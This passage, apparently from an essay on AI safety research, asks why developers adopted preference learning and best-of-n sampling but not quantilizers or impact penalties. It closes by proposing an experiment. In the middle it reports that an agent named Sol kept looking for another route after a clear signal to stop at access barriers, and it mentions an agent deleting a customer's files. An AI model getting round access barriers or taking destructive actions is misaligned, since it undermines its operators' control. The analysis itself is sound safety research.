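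Missing inputs explain the history of assistance games well. In 2018 researchers had a faster way to solve the games, but they had no realistic simulation of someone who wanted help with an essay. Language models supplied one, and work on realistic tasks followed. The results of Suh and colleagues fit this explanation too, because the same training method helped real people only when the simulated user was realistic. The input for preference learning was much easier to get, since a company could pay people to compare answers.

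The explanation works less well for quantilizers. Language models gave developers a distribution they could easily sample from, and developers did start sampling several answers and ranking them. But they took the top answer, a method called best-of-n, instead of choosing randomly among the best as a quantilizer does. Best-of-n takes no more compute, and for the same number of samples it returns a higher-scoring answer on average. A random choice is better only when the highest scores are suspect, and a developer who judges a method by its score will see only that the random choice scores lower.

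Performance also helps explain whether the other proposals were adopted. Preference learning gave developers a better product, while quantilizers often did worse than plain imitation in Carey's experiments. Lower performance can't fully explain the lack of adoption, though, since attainable utility preservation sometimes earned more reward than ordinary training, and people found AssistanceZero helpful. But these results came from games and gave companies little reason to think the methods would improve a chatbot.

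Lack of commercial need may explain why companies didn't use impact penalties around 2020, when few customers let AI agents control their computers, but it can't explain why developers chose other protections once customers did. They more likely chose them because they were easier to implement, since a sandbox needs no training and a targeted reward is easy to calculate.

Language models also changed the problem. An agent in SafeLife had no information showing that people valued the green patterns, so it needed a general measure of impact. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing, so a developer can tell it in one sentence to ask before doing anything hard to undo, and it can apply the instruction to cases nobody listed. The effect of the confirmation policy on Sol is good evidence that such instructions work.

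There is still a case for a general measure. Sol's behavior at access barriers shows that an agent can receive a clear signal to stop and still look for another route. An impact penalty is supposed to work even if the agent doesn't understand or care about the rule it is breaking.

### What the history can't settle

The arrival of language models makes these explanations hard to separate. Within a few years, the models provided simulated users, made it easy to sample from a base distribution, created a market for agents and let developers state rules in plain words. Any of these changes could explain the renewed work on assistance games or the limited use of impact penalties, and dates alone can't show which mattered most.

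Preference learning has the same problem because it had several advantages at once. It had a practical algorithm, an input that money could buy, a clear benefit for the product, and inventors inside a company that could use it. Debate shared some of the inventors but lacked most of the other advantages, so comparing the two shows that working at the right company was not enough, but little else. There are also few cases, all of them well known. Proposals that were cheap to run but forgotten would be the best evidence against the cost explanation, and they are the hardest to find.

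Missing citations don't prove a lack of influence either. People who read about impact penalties or assistance games may have brought the ideas to companies that disclose only part of their training methods. But an engineer who has seen an agent delete a customer's files could decide without any theory that the agent should ask first.

To settle part of the question, a developer could train copies of the same coding agent with equal computation, giving some rewards aimed at known failures and others a general impact penalty. Testing both groups on kinds of damage absent from training would show whether the penalty protects against more of them than the targeted rewards do. If it did, without reducing the number of completed tasks, then neither computation nor performance would explain why developers prefer targeted methods. If it protected no better, developers would have had a good reason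 not to use it, however little computation it required.
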